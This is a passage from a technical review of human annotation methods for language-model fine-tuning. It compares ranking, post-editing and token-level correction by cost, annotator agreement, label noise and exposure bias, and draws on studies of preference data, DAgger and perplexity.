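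The experiment used Claude-2, a model from Anthropic, to make small improvements to the losing answers in an existing set of preference pairs. LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, was trained with reinforcement learning and scored by how often its answers beat those of a fixed reference model.

| Reward model | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| One score per answer, original preference pairs | 46.5% ± 1.8 |
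| One score per answer, edited pairs | 51.2% ± 1.8 |
| One score per token, edited pairs | 51.6% ± 1.8 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the edited pairs. Scoring each token added 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, although Xu and colleagues report that the model with token-level rewards reached its best performance in half the training time.

The abstract calls the editors annotators, but Claude-2 did the editing in the experiment. The result is therefore weak evidence about human editors, who might take minutes over each answer and change more than they need to, as the translators did in 2020. Claude also judged the win rates, and it may have favoured a model trained on its own edits.

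### What a preference pair costs

Published prices for preference pairs vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Skywork built a set of reward models with fewer than 20 trained annotators over roughly nine months. Each judgement took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Even the slowest took less time than the 419-second choice between two long answers. Language models had already checked many of the factual answers, and annotators discarded pairs they couldn't decide. Some of the researchers also annotated without pay, so the true cost may be higher.

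In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) took prices for human data from earlier publications and calculated their own prices for data from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated the price of a human pair from a 2022 data collection in which at least $60,000 was spent on crowdworkers.

| | Human preference pair | Human-written answer | Machine-made preference pair | Machine-written answer |
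| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | $0.10–0.70 | – | – | – |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | $0.67 | $0.50–1.00 | $0.0011 | $0.0023 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | – | $0.010–0.019 | – |

At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, the timing studies imply costs in the same range, about $1.75 for the 419-second choice and about $0.48 per pair for ranking four answers in the onPanda trial.

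Low-cost judgements can be of very little use. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check preference data in three ways and trained a reward model on each result. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the model's average benchmark score rose from 71.0 to 71.4. It reached 72.1 when they also had language models' notes on the task and on what a good answer needed, and 74.2 when they also used search engines and AI assistants under a strict protocol. These aids take time and money, but they account for most of the improvement.

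Liu and colleagues also give an example of how to spend $50,000. Half goes to 50,000 human-checked pairs at $0.50 each. The other half is meant to cover 500,000 pairs labelled by language models at $0.05 each, plus several million filtered automatically at $0.01 each. The 500,000 pairs alone would cost $25,000, so the plan would run over budget by tens of thousands of dollars.

### How to divide a fixed budget

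To test how the price difference affects training, Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT and then DPO, on either human or machine-made preference data of equal cost. The machine-made data brought most of its benefit within a few hundred dollars and then levelled off. The human data on helpfulness became competitive only at $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, and even then did better for only two of the three models. On summarisation, the human data never caught up. Spending the $13,000 on a mixture of the two generally did worse than spending it on the better kind alone.

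The result depends on the assumed price of $1.30 per human pair. At Skywork's lowest price, the same 10,000 pairs would have cost $1,000, still more than the machine-made data but by a much smaller margin. A language model also scored the results, and it may favour the same kinds of answers as the model that labelled the machine-made pairs. In Banerjee and colleagues' check of 50 comparisons per task, the judge agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. On summarisation, though, the two raters agreed only 60% of the time, so matching that rate is not a demanding test.

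A developer who pays people must also decide whether to buy preference pairs or good answers for SFT. Raghavendra and colleagues ran more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks, varying the budget from 100 to 20,000 examples and the share spent on SFT. Spending everything on SFT worked best below 1,000 examples, while spending most of the budget on preference data worked best above that. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT.

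Cutting SFT altogether was a mistake, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often answered with a single word or phrase, and preference training alone did not teach it to reason step by step in the required format. Spending up to a tenth of the budget on SFT before preference training raised the model's score on school mathematics problems by 15 to 20%.

These experiments began with base models, which have learned to predict text but not to answer people. The Llama model in the text-span study had already been fine-tuned, which may be another reason why more SFT didn't improve it.

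Raghavendra and colleagues first assumed that an SFT answer and a preference pair cost the same, then varied the ratio. They put the human price ratio at between 2:1 and 1:1, but the prices they quote give a range from about 1.5:1 down to 0.75:1. Changing the ratio had little effect on the result. Buying mostly preference data after some initial SFT was still better unless SFT answers were much cheaper than preference judgements.

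Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, doubt that there is a single best way to split an annotation budget between SFT and RL. On most tasks, 55% to 75% of the range from no SFT to all SFT gave results within 10% of the best score. This acceptable range generally widened with model size, and splits that worked for a small model usually worked for a larger one. A developer could therefore find a reasonable split through cheap trials on a small model. But 10% is a generous tolerance. If the best score is 60%, a split that scores 54% is still within it, and that loss could be bigger than the one caused by the choice of annotation method. The main experiments also tried only five splits, so the edges of the range are approximate.

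All these budget studies treat SFT answers and preference pairs as separate purchases, but post-editing and token-level correction produce both from the same prompt. Raghavendra and colleagues never used the same prompt for both stages, because doing so gave worse results in their early experiments. If the same applies to edited answers, the preference pair that comes free with an edit is worth less than a pair on a new prompt. This hardly matters for a base model and a budget of a few hundred prompts, because the money should go to SFT answers, which favours editing over ranking.

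## How far do annotators agree when they rank, edit or correct tokens?

Usually only one annotator works on each prompt, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed. Studies that collect several judgements of the same answers find moderate agreement for all three methods. Most raw figures lie between 0.2 and 0.55, on scales where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

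Two people who toss coins will agree half the time, so researchers subtract the agreement that luck alone would produce. The simplest correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed share of agreements and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two annotators compare ten pairs of answers and agree on eight. If each of them picked the first answer five times, Pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. If each picked it nine times, perhaps because a stronger model wrote it, Pₑ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The same eight agreements then give a kappa of −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

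Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators by averaging agreement over every pair of them. Suppose three annotators choose between answers A and B on four prompts, and their votes are AAA, AAB, ABB and BBB. All pairs of annotators agree on the first and last prompts, and one pair in three agrees on the others, so Pₒ is 2/3. Each answer received six votes, so Pₑ is 1/2 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.33.

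Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For the same votes, the observed disagreement Dₒ is 1/3. The expected disagreement Dₑ is 6/11 because alpha never pairs a vote with itself, and alpha is 0.39. Alpha can also be calculated when some votes are missing, and on a rating scale it can treat 1 against 5 as a worse disagreement than 4 against 5. Weighted Cohen's kappa also takes the size of a disagreement into account, for two annotators.

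### What wrong labels do to a model

Preference training can improve a model even when many of the labels are wrong. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured how often a trained model's answers won as the share of wrong labels rose. Below 30% wrong labels, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45%, but purely random labels made the model worse.

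Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, give a theoretical account of this pattern. They assume that each label flips with probability ε and prove that the model's error stays near zero as long as ε is below

1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) )

where N is the number of pairs and γ measures how tightly each kind of example clusters. Quadrupling the data roughly halves the distance between the tolerable noise rate and one half. When the clusters are loose, it takes far more data to reach the same tolerance. The proof covers a simplified model with random flips. If most annotators share a weakness for long answers, their errors all point the same way, and more data only teaches the weakness better.

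Estimates of noise in public preference datasets range from minor to nearly 50%, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). Any such estimate has to use a substitute for the true label, because the true label is unknown.

### Ratings and rankings of translations

Many people consider ranking easier than rating, and so more reliable. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on German–English translations of TED talks. They chose 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and 14 others chose the better of each pair or declared no preference. A quarter of the material appeared twice, to check whether people agreed with themselves.

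| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha between annotators | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after standardising each person's ratings | 0.28 | – |
| Alpha with one's own earlier judgement | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Alpha between the most self-consistent annotators | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |
| BLEU after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

Annotators agreed with each other about as much when rating outputs as when comparing them. Ratings can be standardised to a common mean and spread to correct for harsh and generous raters, but preferences can't be corrected this way. Annotators were more consistent with themselves when comparing outputs, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant.

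Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of judgement and used it to improve a translation system. The ratings gave a slightly larger gain. Keeping only the eight most consistent raters nearly doubled agreement, but the final system still scored 28.1. The same method reached only 28.2 with rewards computed from reference translations, which involve no human inconsistency. The small number of rated translations probably limited the system more than the raters' reliability did.

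Later work on language models supports comparison a little more. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators at the data company Scale AI rate and compare the same answers. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Reward models trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on a standard benchmark, those trained on preferences scored 92.7%, and a combination of the two reached 94.1%.

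### How filtering raises the figures

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators. Specialists judged the science and programming questions. Agreement was only slightly lower, at 0.857, for the multilingual part. The researchers calculated these figures after removing much of the disagreement, which may partly explain why they look far better than anything from 2018.

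Three to five people judged each pair, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three judgements closest to one another, then dropped the pair if even those three were more than two points apart. If five annotators answer −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2, the filter keeps 1, 2 and 2, so the recorded judgements nearly agree although two of the five people preferred the first answer. Choosing the closest three of five would raise measured agreement even among people who answered at random.

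The earlier HelpSteer2-Preference dataset used the same scale and a similar filter. Its agreement score was 0.489 before filtering and 0.843 after, and discarding pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878. The unfiltered score better indicates how reliable one annotator's ranking is. For comparison, the 2020 study of error marking found an alpha of 0.54 for post-edits and 0.20 for error marks.

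### Mistakes or differences in taste

Filtering out disagreements makes sense if the dissenting annotator made a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual judgements in two datasets and concluded that most disagreement has other causes. Annotators differed on which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

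The researchers examined samples of these pairs by hand. The most common cause of disagreement was length. For example, one answer to whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift had 356 words and the other had 53, and reasonable people will choose differently between them. Formatting and unclear prompts were also frequent causes, while factual errors and faulty output contributed to the disagreement in 14% of the disputed pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The classification is uncertain, since the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (a kappa of about 0.59).

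Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained in the usual way favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. A language model trained on those rewards would learn one group's preferences as if everyone shared them. The researchers therefore trained reward models to predict a range of scores, which made it easier to tell pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on.

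A cleaning experiment also suggests that disputed labels are often not simply wrong. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. The best method removed a pair when most of six reward models disagreed with its label, and it gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. Reversing those labels instead gave worse results than no cleaning on three of the four. If the labels had mostly been mistakes, reversing them should have worked about as well as removing the pairs. However, the results were also scored by a reward model, which may favor the same responses as the six models used for cleaning.

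Carelessness still causes some of the disagreement. The students in 2018 often contradicted their own earlier judgements, which differences in taste between people cannot explain. A project could roughly estimate how much of its disagreement comes from such inconsistency by showing each annotator some pairs twice.

### Preferences from users

Chatbots sometimes show users two answers and ask which they prefer. Users know best what they wanted, but nobody trains them or checks their choices. In the one large test in the 2018 literature, users of an e-commerce site gave 148,000 star ratings to about 70,000 translated product titles, and a translation system learned nothing useful from the ratings. The same training methods had worked with simulated ratings, so Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that the users' ratings were unreliable.

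Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careful users. The chatbot takes its two answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and each user picks the stronger model's answer with probability

P = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often an attentive person would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (random clicking) to 1. If μ is 0.74, a user who picks the stronger model 62% of the time has an η of 0.5. The method estimates η from each user's record and discards the least attentive users.

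In the experiments, discarding the bottom fifth of users raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version from 58% to 64% in one setting, but only from 67% to 68% in another. The users were simulated, with attentive choices made by a reward model and careless ones made at random, so the results do not show how reliable real users are. The method may also mistake taste for carelessness, since a user who reads closely but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive.

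### Where is the first error?

Token-level correction requires a more exact judgement than ranking because the annotator has to choose one place in the answer. Yang and colleagues had four annotators independently correct the same rollout for each of 21 image-description prompts. For each of the 84 annotations, the researchers found the first token where the accepted answer differed from the rollout.

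Two annotators chose exactly the same position in 30.95% of comparisons, against 0.20% if they had picked positions at random. They chose positions within four tokens of each other in 44.44% of comparisons, against about 1.84% at random. When two annotators corrected the same position, they chose the same replacement 69.44% of the time, so they made the same correction in only about one in five of all comparisons.

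The random baseline is low because the answers were long, around 500 tokens by the baseline's formula. The exact agreement converts to a kappa of about 0.31, in the same range as raw preference judgements. Random positions are also an easy baseline to beat. One annotator in the trial said that onPanda's probability colours sped up the work by showing which tokens to check first, so some of the agreement may come from annotators following the same colours.

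Two careful annotators can easily correct different tokens in the same answer. In the Everest answer from the first section, "Mount Everest lies on the border between Nepal and India", one might replace "India" with "China". Another might replace "Nepal" with "China" and let the model continue with "and Nepal", which also makes the sentence correct. If the answer omits a fact, annotators could add it in several places. Annotators also have different standards, so one may change a clumsy phrase near the beginning while another reads on to the first false statement.

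Such differences do little harm to SFT data, since both accepted answers may be good, but they matter more for training on the corrections themselves. If one annotator corrects token 40 and another makes the first change at token 90, the second read token 40 and left it unchanged. In more than two thirds of the comparisons, one annotator accepted a token that the other corrected. Either one missed an error or the other rejected an acceptable token, and the training data would label the token as wrong in both cases.

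### Can models make the same corrections?

The same paper tests whether models could take over the annotator's job. Panda-CVL is a set of 7,491 annotation sessions, mostly in Chinese and about images. Its test set contains 2,126 answers, of which annotators accepted 652 and corrected 1,474. A model is given the prompt and the answer, and must either accept the answer or replace its first error. The replacement counts only if it matches the annotator's in position and wording. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that the model also accepts and the share of corrected answers for which its replacement matches.

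| Model (developer) | Good answers accepted | Same first error found | Same correction made | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 53.4% | 15.3% | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 17.4% | 24.5% | 15.8% | 16.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 26.4% | 18.5% | 10.6% | 15.1% |
| Step-5-Preview (StepFun) | 32.2% | 16.4% | 9.8% | 15.0% |

The best F1 was 17.1%. If annotators make the same correction about one time in five, a second human who accepted every good answer would score only about 33%. GPT-6 found the annotator's first error in 24.5% of the bad answers, not far below the 31% agreement between people. When it found the error, it made the same replacement about 65% of the time, compared with 69% for people. The comparison is rough because the 21 repeated prompts were all image descriptions and the test set is more varied.

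A model can therefore score low on exact matches without correcting badly, since it may have fixed a real error somewhere else. Collecting several human corrections per answer and accepting a match with any of them would make the test fairer. Having annotators judge whether each of the model's corrections is valid would be better still, though it requires new human work for every model tested.

The first column is more worrying for anyone who wants to replace human correctors. GPT-6 accepted only 17.4% of the answers that annotators had accepted. Token-level correction stops when the corrector accepts the answer, so at that rate GPT-6 would make nearly five more corrections, on average, to an answer that a person considered finished. Some of those answers may contain faults that the annotator missed. The repeated annotations can't show how many, because they all started from fresh rollouts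 and no second annotator checked an accepted answer.

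## What is exposure bias, and can edited text cause it?

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model always continues from the correct text. If the answer reads "Mount Everest lies on the border between Nepal and China", the model predicts what comes after "China", even if it would have written "India" itself. When the model answers a user, it continues from its own text. If it has written "India", it must go on from there, and its training may never have included a good answer that does so.

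Ranzato et al. (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch exposure bias because training exposes the model only to given text, never to its own predictions. Any SFT answer that the model didn't write creates some mismatch. If an editor opens an answer with "Straddling the frontier of Nepal and China", the model learns to continue from those words, although it would probably open its own answer with "Mount Everest lies". The harm depends on whether a model that strays from familiar text recovers or gets steadily worse.

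### Why small errors might compound

The argument that it gets worse comes from imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert, such as a human driver. A state is the situation at a given step, which for a language model is the text so far. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the system only on states that the expert visited. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual way of training a language model on given text is a form of behaviour cloning.

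Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the extra cost of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the bound as

J(system) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the total cost of a task, T is the number of steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the system's error rate in the expert's states. There are T steps at which the first mistake can happen, each with a probability of at most about ε. In the worst case, the mistake leads to a state that training never covered, and the system gets every remaining step wrong.

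If a model makes an error at one token in a thousand, and the errors are independent, a 300-token answer has a 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, chance of being error-free. About 26% of its answers therefore contain at least one error. This is an effect of length, not of compounding, which concerns what happens after the first error.

| Answer length | Answers with an error | Wrong tokens per answer if errors don't spread | Wrong tokens per answer if everything after the first error is wrong | Bound (T²ε) |
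| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tokens | 10% | 0.1 | 5 | 10 |
| 300 tokens | 26% | 0.3 | 41 | 90 |
| 600 tokens | 45% | 0.6 | 149 | 360 |

Doubling the length from 300 to 600 tokens doubles the number of wrong tokens if errors don't spread, but multiplies it by 3.6 if each error makes every later token wrong. Ross and colleagues cite tasks on which the growth is quadratic, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. Ordinary answers fall in between. Wrongly putting Everest on the Indian border doesn't spoil a later sentence about Hillary and Norgay, but a false step early in a proof can ruin the rest.

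### DAgger and token-level correction

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form, the expert first demonstrates the task and the system trains on the demonstrations. Then the system attempts the task, and the expert records the right action for every state it reaches, including the bad ones. The system trains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. Ross and colleagues tried it on a racing game, where a person supplied the correct steering for views of the track that the system had reached by its own driving.

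For a system with error rate ε in the states it reaches itself, the bound becomes

J(system) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A car that has drifted to the edge of the track needs a few steps to get back, so u is small. If u is 5 and the error rate is again 0.001, the extra cost over 300 steps is at most 1.5, against 90 for behaviour cloning. If a single mistake is irreparable, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

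DAgger was hard to apply to text because it needs someone to name the right next word after whatever the model has written. Ranzato and colleagues describe a substitute, Data as Demonstrator (DAD), which feeds the model some of its own words but still takes the target from the same position in the reference sentence. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", DAD trains it to write "walk" again. In token-level correction, a human annotator instead supplies the right token to follow what the model wrote.

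DAgger then keeps the learner's mistakes and labels the states that follow them. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this as its main advantage, since the expert teaches the learner to recover. Token-level correction removes the mistakes, so the accepted Everest answer doesn't contain "India". A DAgger-style sample would keep "Nepal and India" and train the model on what a careful writer would put next, perhaps "or rather, Nepal and China". In terms of the bound, token-level correction can lower ε, but its SFT samples don't lower u.

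For a short factual answer this is probably the right choice, because readers would rather have a correct sentence than a mistake and an apology. The lack of training in how to recover from a mistake may matter more when the model works through a long task with other software, since an agent that has already sent a message to the wrong person can't go back and replace the token. The preference pairs that Yang and colleagues build from the discarded versions can teach a model that the "India" version is worse, but not how to continue after writing "India".

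DAgger also retrains the system between rounds of labelling, so the expert always sees the current system's mistakes. Yang and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a similar loop in which each new batch of annotations updates the model that the annotators are correcting.

### What the perplexities show

The efficiency trial of the three methods also measured the perplexity of the answers under the rollout model. The natural logarithm of perplexity is the average surprise per token, in nats, and one divided by perplexity is a typical token's probability (strictly, the geometric mean). The conversions in the table are approximate because the reported perplexities are averages over several answers.

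| Answers | Perplexity | Nats per token | Typical token probability | Nats in a 300-token answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh rollouts | 1.171 | 0.16 | 85% | 47 |
| Top-ranked of four rollouts | 1.161 | 0.15 | 86% | 45 |
| Token-level correction | 1.181 | 0.17 | 85% | 50 |
| Post-editing | 1.596 | 0.47 | 63% | 140 |

Post-editing adds about 93 nats to a 300-token answer. A word with a probability of 1% accounts for 4.6 nats, so around 20 such words would explain the difference. The average is the same whether those words form one new sentence at the end or are scattered through the text. Their position matters a good deal for exposure bias, however, because an edit changes the context only for the predictions after it, which are nearly all of them if the edit is in the first sentence and only a few if it is in the last.

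A low average can therefore hide a large mismatch. If the model would choose an answer's opening word only once in 10,000 times, that word adds 9.2 nats to the answer's total surprisal. Over 300 tokens, that is 0.03 nats per token, which raises the perplexity by about 3%. Yang and colleagues found that perplexity varies by about 2.8% between ordinary rollouts on the same prompt, so the increase would not stand out. Yet the other 299 tokens follow a beginning that the model would almost never write.

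The gap between token-level correction and fresh rollouts is even smaller. Over 500 tokens, roughly the length of the image descriptions, it totals about 4 nats, which is as much as a single word with a probability between 1% and 2% would add. Each answer had about seven replacements, so most of them may have been words the model already gave a fair probability, or the continuations may have been more predictable than usual and offset the surprising words.

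The sampling settings also affect the comparison. Yang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8, which means that the software draws only from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 80%. If four candidates have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, it keeps the first two and never draws the third. An annotator who clicks that third candidate picks a token that no rollout could contain at that point. These settings keep the perplexity of rollouts low, so human wording looks more unusual beside them than it would beside samples from the model's full probabilities. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they computed perplexity from the full probabilities or from those at the lower temperature. Using the lower temperature would widen the gap further.

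With ranking, the model writes every word of the top-ranked answer, but the annotator decides which answers enter the dataset. Choosing one answer out of four can make any particular answer at most four times as common as in plain sampling, which is 1.4 nats for the whole text, too little to noticeably change perplexity. If annotators regularly choose the answer with headings, the data will contain far more headings than the model usually writes, even though its perplexity looks normal. Some of this shift is deliberate, since developers want the model to give more of the kind of answers that annotators prefer.

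Perplexity is also computed on existing text, so it doesn't measure how a model behaves when it writes on its own. Arora and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The logarithm of its perplexity on given text had a correlation of 0.9997 with its average error per token, but only 0.40 with the errors that built up in its own text.

### Training towards improbable words

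Edited text can also disturb a model without any mismatch in what comes before. To choose a token, the model computes a raw score for each candidate and converts the scores into probabilities. Ranzato and colleagues give the gradient of the standard training loss with respect to those scores:

∂L/∂o = p − y

Here o is the list of scores, p is the list of probabilities, and y is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. Suppose the model gives "India" a probability of 0.6 and "China" 0.3, and the target is "China". Training pushes the score of "China" up with a strength of 0.7 and the score of "India" down with a strength of 0.6. If "China" already had a probability of 0.9, the upward push would be only 0.1.

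The model already gives most tokens in its own rollout a high probability, so SFT on them changes it little. A human word with a probability of 1% gets a push of 0.99. Developers want that strong push when the word corrects an error, as "China" does, but a needless rewrite such as "straddling the frontier" gets an equally strong one. Strong pushes may also damage abilities the model already had, which is a separate question about training results.

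Exposure bias concerns the text before a prediction, whereas this effect concerns the predicted word. A single edit usually introduces both. "China" is an improbable target, and once inserted, it becomes part of the text from which the model must predict the rest.

Perplexity measures the second effect more directly. If it is computed from the model's full probabilities, the 0.16 and 0.47 nats per token are the SFT loss on fresh rollouts and post-edited answers before training starts, so post-edited answers begin with about three times the loss. The two effects have different remedies. A developer could leave the human-written tokens out of the loss, so that the model reads them without being trained to write them. That would remove the large updates those tokens cause, but the answers would still have unfamiliar beginnings. Collecting fresh rollouts as the model changes would help with that.

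### Evidence that errors accumulate

Ranzato and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to write headlines, translations and image captions. Their method, MIXER, begins with ordinary training on given text. The model then writes the last two or three words of each sentence and is rewarded for a high score on the evaluation measure. It writes more of each sentence as training continues, until it writes the whole sentence. The table compares MIXER with ordinary training and with DAD, using ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a reference, for headlines and BLEU for translations and captions.

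| Task | Given text only | DAD | MIXER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headlines | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Translations | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Captions | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

MIXER scored best on every task, but besides feeding the model its own words, it trained directly for the evaluation score. DAD also feeds the model its own words but keeps the ordinary loss, so it comes closer to isolating exposure bias. It improved translations a good deal and captions slightly, but made headlines worse. The training sentences were at most 15 or 25 words long, which leaves little room for errors to compound.

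Arora and colleagues tested longer texts by having GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages from their first 50 tokens up to a total of 512. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia served as the expert. The researchers compared the error that built up in the model's own text with the total it would have reached at its ordinary error rate per token. The error was 39% higher than that total with sampling at a temperature of 1, 25% higher at a temperature of 1.2, and 61% higher when the model always took the most likely token.

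Arora and colleagues describe the growth as near-quadratic, but over about 460 tokens the model's total error was at most 1.7 times what it would be without accumulation, while the theoretical upper bound is about 460 times. The stand-in expert is another weakness. It scored GPT-2's strangest text, which was also unlike its own training text, so some of the measured error may have been its own.

### Evidence that models recover

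He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested the claim more directly. If a model writes badly because it has to continue its own text, it should write much better when it continues real text. They trained language models on Wikipedia, gave each one openings of 20 to 60 words that were either real or written by the same model, and compared the next 20 words it wrote.

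The difference was around 1% on automatic measures, and it didn't grow with the length of the beginning. People gave the text almost the same quality ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. After 60 words, the continuations averaged 3.61 for genuine beginnings and 3.59 for the model's own. Ratings of how well the text fitted its beginning differed by about 3%, again without a clear trend.

Shuffling the words of a genuine beginning did more harm, lowering BLEU scores by 6 to 10%, but the loss shrank as the model generated more text. He et al. call this self-recovery and suggest that it counteracts exposure bias.

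These results are more consistent with those of Arora and colleagues than they may seem. GPT-2's excess error grew roughly in proportion to length, so 39% after 460 tokens implies about 5% after 60. The two studies used different measures, but both suggest that exposure bias does little harm in short texts.

Neither the automatic measures nor the human ratings show that a model recovers from a false statement, a kind of error that matters more for alignment data than shuffled words. The automatic measures compared the continuations with other Wikipedia text, and the raters judged whether the writing was grammatical, informative and logical. A model that has placed Everest on the Indian border could therefore score well by writing two fluent paragraphs about Indian climbing permits.

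### A challenge to the square

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, question the theory itself. The older analysis counts whether each action is right or wrong, but language models train on the log-probability of each token. For that loss, and for an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

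J(expert) − J(system) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

J is now a reward, so higher is better. R is the largest total reward that a task can earn, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the system could learn. The length T doesn't appear. If a reader marks a whole answer from 0 to 1, R is 1, and a long answer needs no more demonstrations than a short one as long as it doesn't require a more complex model. If every token earns its own reward, R equals T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T².

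The proof compares whole answers. The system and the expert write the same text until the system first departs from what the expert would do, so the chance that they differ somewhere in an answer is the same whichever of them is writing. Training on the expert's text already reduces that chance. In the worked example, if any error makes an answer worthless, the total loss is the 26% of answers that contain one. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method, including DAgger, can beat this result on every kind of task without further assumptions.

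Their result assumes that the model can represent the expert exactly and that it uses the same parameters at every step. Transformers, the usual design for language models, do use the same parameters at every step, but it is doubtful that a model can exactly represent a team of annotators with different habits. Learning from experts who vary their choices also takes more demonstrations, because the guaranteed error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n. In general, interaction with the expert doesn't remove the need for these extra demonstrations.

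In the experiments, error did not grow with length for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. It did grow in the test closest to language, where a model had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues explain that the longer task is more complex and so requires a more complex model.

Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which DAgger easily outperforms behaviour cloning. The expert's first move is random and very hard to copy, but a bad first move is easy to correct at the second step. Behaviour cloning has to learn the first move, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction. They concede that the example is somewhat contrived. An editor's prose style may be similar, since it is hard to learn from a few hundred answers and a model can be correct without it.

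### Edited answers and short fine-tuning

The dispute has not changed the usual advice. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still presents DAgger as a way to make a learned system robust when it drifts from the expert's states. Yang and colleagues (2026) cite the papers by Ranzato and Arora, but neither of the two papers that cast doubt on the problem. All four papers on text or theory used models far smaller than today's, and none trained on edited answers.

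That last gap matters because fine-tuning differs from the training in these experiments. He and colleagues trained their models on tens of millions of words of Wikipedia, so the models' own openings came to resemble Wikipedia and little mismatch remained. A few hundred edited answers may change a model only partly. It could learn to continue an editor's opening but still open answers in its own way. The mismatch would then persist after training, which is the most plausible way for edited text to cause exposure bias.

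Token-level correction largely avoids exposure bias, because everything before the first correction is the model's own text and later corrections change only a few words. Post-editing can avoid it too if the editor makes only small changes, such as replacing "India" with "China". Rewritten openings and restyled sentences create the risk, which should be greatest in long answers, where more of the text depends on them.

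## Does data close to the model's own output train better?

Supervised fine-tuning on text in the model's own wording usually harms the model's other abilities less than fine-tuning on human text or another model's text, and it often teaches the task at least as well. In preference training, the result depends on how good the model's own answers already are. Most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and none of the experiments compares post-edited answers with token-corrected ones.

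### Human solutions and the model's own

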